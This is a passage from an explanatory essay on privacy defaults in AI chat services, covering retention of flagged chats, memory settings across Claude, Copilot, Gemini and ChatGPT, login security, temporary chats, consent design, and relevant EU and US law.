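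A provider can also keep suspicious chats longer than ordinary ones. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the scores those systems assigned for up to seven. Keeping the scores after deleting the text is a useful compromise, because staff can look for patterns across months without holding the conversations. The drawback is that chats flagged by mistake may also be kept longer. If the system wrongly flagged Ines's server address and password as part of a hacking attempt, her file could remain in storage for two years, while an ordinary deleted chat would be gone in 30 days.

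This answers much of the objection but not all of it. If no system detects a fraud at the time, no chats are flagged, and investigators who learn of it two months later will have none to examine. Providers would have to accept missing some cases in order to store far fewer innocent conversations.

### Memory off, or memory with limits?

Turning memory off by default would stop details from one chat appearing in another, which is how the tool in the earlier example revealed Ines's treatment to her business partner. It would also remove a compact profile that a thief could read in a minute. The chats would remain in the account, so a patient thief could still piece the details together.

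Leaving memory on by default is easier to justify than training on chats by default, because memory benefits the user directly. In the US survey, chat history was the only kind of data that people were willing, on average, to share for more personalised answers. Their agreement was cautious, though, and being willing to share chat history doesn't mean agreeing to have it used without being asked.

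Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that memory is on by default for consumers, but that Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user allows it. The first time Claude leaves something out for this reason, it shows a notice with an option to allow such memories. Claude never saves some things, including government ID numbers and financial account numbers, even if the user asks. Microsoft also designs Copilot's general memory to leave out sensitive data, and offers a separate optional feature for health.

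Gemini and ChatGPT are less restrictive. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats when memory is on, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that such information can appear in memory if the user shares it.

The middle course keeps most of the convenience, because few people need a chat tool to remember sensitive details, such as their religion, to get help with everyday tasks. But it relies on software to recognise those details, and that software will make mistakes. It might miss "Drives to the clinic every second Thursday", for example, which may suggest an illness but doesn't name one. Anthropic's examples of what Claude never saves don't include passwords, so users shouldn't assume that a password in a chat stays out of memory.

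People with a chronic illness face more inconvenience than others because they would have to explain their condition again in each chat. Answering a single question at the right moment, like the one Claude asks, takes them a few seconds.

Microsoft also uses Copilot conversation history to help choose adverts if the user's settings allow both personalisation and personalised adverts. It should ask permission for this separately, because a person who wants Copilot to remember her programming language hasn't asked for adverts based on her chats.

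### Stronger login

A second login step would protect Ines from most thieves who have only her password, but not from an infostealer or a dishonest hosting company.

Users can get locked out of their accounts. Someone who loses their phone and has no other way to confirm a login must contact OpenAI, which takes up to a few days to verify who they are and then emails them a one-time login. OpenAI does this only once per account, so a person who loses a second phone a year later could lose the account for good, along with any work saved in it. This is a serious risk for people who change phone numbers often or share a phone with their family.

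OpenAI's strictest option would therefore be a bad default. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) aims it at journalists, dissidents and others at high risk, and warns that support staff can't help them recover an account. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required it for individuals with access to its most capable cybersecurity models, which is reasonable because a thief in one of those accounts could do far more damage than a thief in Ines's.

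For everyone else, Google's approach is a better guide. A provider could turn on the second login step only for users who already have two working ways to prove who they are, and prompt the others to add one. Before making the step compulsory, OpenAI could also stop limiting recovery to a single use.

Enrolling in OpenAI's Advanced Account Security automatically excludes the account's chats from training, a feature that would suit many more people. OpenAI evidently recognises that people who need strong protection from thieves may also want privacy from the company, and that they shouldn't have to find a second setting to get it.

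### Would safer defaults make people careless?

A user who hears that a tool is "private by default" might paste things she would otherwise hold back. This worry has some basis, since over a third of the UK respondents in Malki and colleagues' study wrongly thought that opting out would make a model forget what it had learned from them.

Providers keep temporary chats for three to 30 days, although the name suggests that they vanish when the window closes. Google's reviewers may read them to protect users or the public. A court can also extend the retention period. VentureBeat reported that the 2025 order in the newspapers' lawsuit made OpenAI preserve temporary chats too.

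No study cited here measured whether safer defaults lead people to disclose more. The effect is probably small for someone like Ines, because she pasted her password without weighing the risk, but the label could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to describe an affair.

Providers can prevent much of this false reassurance through plain wording. "We delete this chat after 30 days, and staff may read it if our systems flag it" is less reassuring than "temporary", but it gives users information they can act on. Leaving the defaults weak to keep people nervous is unlikely to help, since many people in the surveys were already nervous and shared their data anyway.

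### Who should decide?

Every account has to start with some setting, and today the company that benefits from the data chooses it. Some users want a tool that remembers everything, and some are glad to help improve a model they use for free. They can fairly object to privacy researchers overruling them, but a stricter default still lets them change the setting, as long as the provider doesn't remove unrelated features based on what they choose.

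The objection is stronger against a long series of questions. If a new user must decide about training, retention, memory, adverts and login before her first chat, she will click whatever makes the screens go away. A provider should ask only where reasonable people differ and the answer has lasting effects. Training qualifies because nobody can remove a chat from a finished model. The provider could limit memory at first and ask about sensitive subjects when one first comes up. Retention needs no question if the default is moderate and easy to change.

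When personalisation is on, Microsoft Copilot shows users a notice with an opt-out link at the start of their first few conversations and periodically afterwards. Repeating the notice reaches people who clicked through the first screen, though they may learn to ignore it as well.

Defaults outside the settings page matter just as much. Chat tools can protect users who never change a setting by keeping share links out of search engines, checking messages for keys before sending them, and letting connectors read data but not send it. Sealed hardware also protects these users' data on the provider's side.

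### What the law requires

Article 25(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires companies to process by default only the personal data they need for each specific purpose. This applies to how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it and who can see it. They must also ensure that personal data doesn't become accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

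The part about public access closely fits share links. A user who ticked ChatGPT's "discoverable" box had intervened, even if she misunderstood what it did. Grok's users had clicked "share", but nobody had asked them about search engines, so it is much harder to argue that they chose to let everyone find their chats. If Ines shared a chat containing her customers' addresses, the customers wouldn't have intervened at all.

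Article 25(2) is less useful against training by default, because the company defines its own purposes. If one of them is improving its models, it can argue that it needs chats for that. Under EU and UK law, Google relies on "legitimate interests" to use chats to improve its models. This legal basis doesn't require consent, although users may have a right to object. Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory. A regulator could decide that training on ordinary users' chats isn't necessary, or that users' interests outweigh the company's, but the article's text doesn't settle the matter.

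The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to sell digital products with secure default settings, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. As adopted, the law has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, but the rule on defaults doesn't apply until 11 December 2027.

The act covers hardware and software, including apps installed on a phone or computer. It also covers a manufacturer's remote processing if the product can't perform one of its functions without it. A chat app that depends on its provider's servers is therefore probably covered, but a chat tool available only as a website may not be. Because the act is mainly about keeping attackers out, it could strengthen the case for better login protection but would probably do little about training or memory.

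The United States has no general federal law on privacy defaults, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has occasionally used that power on default settings. In 2022 it brought a case against Epic Games, whose game Fortnite had voice and text chat on by default, which let strangers talk to children. In the settlement, Epic agreed to turn both off by default for children and teenagers.

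The case shows that a default can be unlawful in the United States even when users can change it. But the case involved children and a danger the FTC could identify. A provider that trains on adults' chats, discloses this in its policy and offers a working opt-out would be much harder to challenge. The FTC would have a stronger case against a provider that promised not to keep chats and then kept them.
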